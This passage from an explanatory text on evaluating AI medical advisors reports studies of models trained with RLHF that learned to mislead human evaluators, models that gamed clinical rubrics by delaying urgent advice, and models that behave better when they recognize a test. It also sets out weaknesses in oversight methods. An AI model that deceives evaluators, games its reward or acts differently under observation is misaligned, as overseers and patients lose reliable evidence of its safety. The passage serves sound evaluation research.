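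Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

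For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they gave the reward when a program passed its two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

| Change after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
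|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by evaluators | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely rose. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They had been shown arguments that used invented or selectively chosen evidence, and programs that were hard to read but passed every test the evaluators thought of.

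These results are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. For example, in the reading task with the task-specific reward, the reward model saw the question and the two answers but not the passage, so it could reward only what sounded plausible. When the three researchers corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the others, so those results are in doubt but not refuted. The researchers do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The experiment mainly shows what can happen when the reward has little connection to the truth, and is weaker evidence of how often ordinary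 training goes wrong in this way.

Later work found a similar effect in medical advice, though with AI judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on models trained for clinical consultation against a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. After training, the answers covered five percentage points more of the criteria, but their appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The result held for models of two sizes and in every repetition. Two AI judges from other model families, given the answers without the rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of the comparisons and the other in nearly all.

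Abou Mrad and colleagues explain how a model could gain points by answering worse. The reward added up separate items, so a model could delay the decisive instruction, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, and recover the points by adding other advice. That delay plainly makes the answer worse, although nobody measured harm to patients.

Training for other goals can also make a model less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) checked more than 466,000 factual claims that models made in 91,000 conversations. Training that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The study concerned politics rather than medicine, and persuasion was the stated goal, but training an advisor on approval can also reward persuasiveness. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found a similar effect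 for warmth, which patients and evaluators both tend to like.

### Advisors that recognize a test

Since 2025, developers and outside testers have repeatedly found that advanced language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. A model's written reasoning may include a remark that the situation looks artificial or that someone is probably checking its behavior. Models tend to behave better when such remarks appear. This pattern alone proves little, because the most artificial tests may also be the easiest to behave well in. But when researchers altered models' internal activity to make them less likely to treat a situation as a test, some models behaved worse, so recognizing a test seems to account for part of the good behavior.

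An advisor can behave differently in tests without any plan to deceive. Medical test cases are often tidy summaries with one correct answer, while real patients' records are long, repetitive and sometimes wrong. An advisor trained on many test-like cases may learn habits that it applies only to such cases. Whether or not it intends to deceive, a high score on a test it can recognize is poor evidence of how it will behave with patients.

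The Stanford group had to hide the advisor's identity from the evaluators, but evaluators of a language model also have to hide the evaluation from the model. The Boston emergency-room study gave the model each record exactly as the hospital kept it, which probably hid the test better than a polished summary would have. A hospital could go further by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the advisor's daily work. Evaluators can't rely on the model's reasoning to check whether the disguise worked, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

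### Checks that training has not touched

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose testing each changed system against the version it would replace, on sealed cases not used in development. The assessors should not have helped build the AI judge or choose the new version, and should not know which system wrote what. In the example with hidden mistakes, suppose new assessors overlook half of those mistakes instead of 90%. After two rounds of training, they would reject about half of the advisor's remaining errors, while the original judges would reject 13%. But new assessors with the same medical training as the original judges may overlook the same mistakes.

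Fresh cases solve a different problem, which is that a team can fit a model to its judge without retraining it, by trying many sets of instructions and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a team compares 20 versions on 100 cases and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 87% on average, by luck. On new cases it will fall back to about 80%. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that sealed cases also lose their independence once developers use the results to guide revisions, so evaluators need a supply of new cases or strict limits on how often developers see the results.

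Consistency checks can reveal some errors without a known answer. Letsinger used them on MYCIN's human evaluators, and overseers can use them on an advisor by asking the same yes-or-no question in two ways. If the answers conflict, exactly one is wrong, so an advisor that contradicts itself on 12% of such pairs must get at least 6% of its answers wrong. Its actual error rate could be much higher, because it can make the same mistake both times. MYCIN would have passed perfectly if someone had entered the same findings twice, whatever the quality of its rules. Developers who reward consistency in training will reward consistent mistakes as much as correct answers.

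Objecting to an answer is a harsher test of consistency. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were less likely to accept a counterargument when their original answer was correct, so changing an answer is some evidence that the first one was wrong. But too much pressure makes the check useless. A casually confident objection changed the answer 84.5% of the time and was among the worst at producing corrections. The paper recommends presenting the disagreement in a new session, as an evaluation task. Overseers can do this by giving the model both answers without revealing which one it chose.

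Monitoring after release avoids artificial tests because it examines advice given to real patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend rerunning a fixed set of cases to check whether known faults have returned, much as MYCIN's builders advised. They add that clinicians should review fresh cases, because a fixed set cannot show how the system performs on current patients. Some of these should be cases that an AI judge has passed. In one evaluation the article cites, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. If the clinicians begin to disagree with the judge more often, they have to work out whether the advisor, the judge or the mix of patients has changed.

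Random review is slow to find uncommon faults. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Suppose an update causes a dangerous omission in one note out of 1,000. If clinicians reviewed 100 random notes a week and always recognized the omission, they would take ten weeks on average to find the first one. By then the software would have produced about 10,000 notes with the omission.
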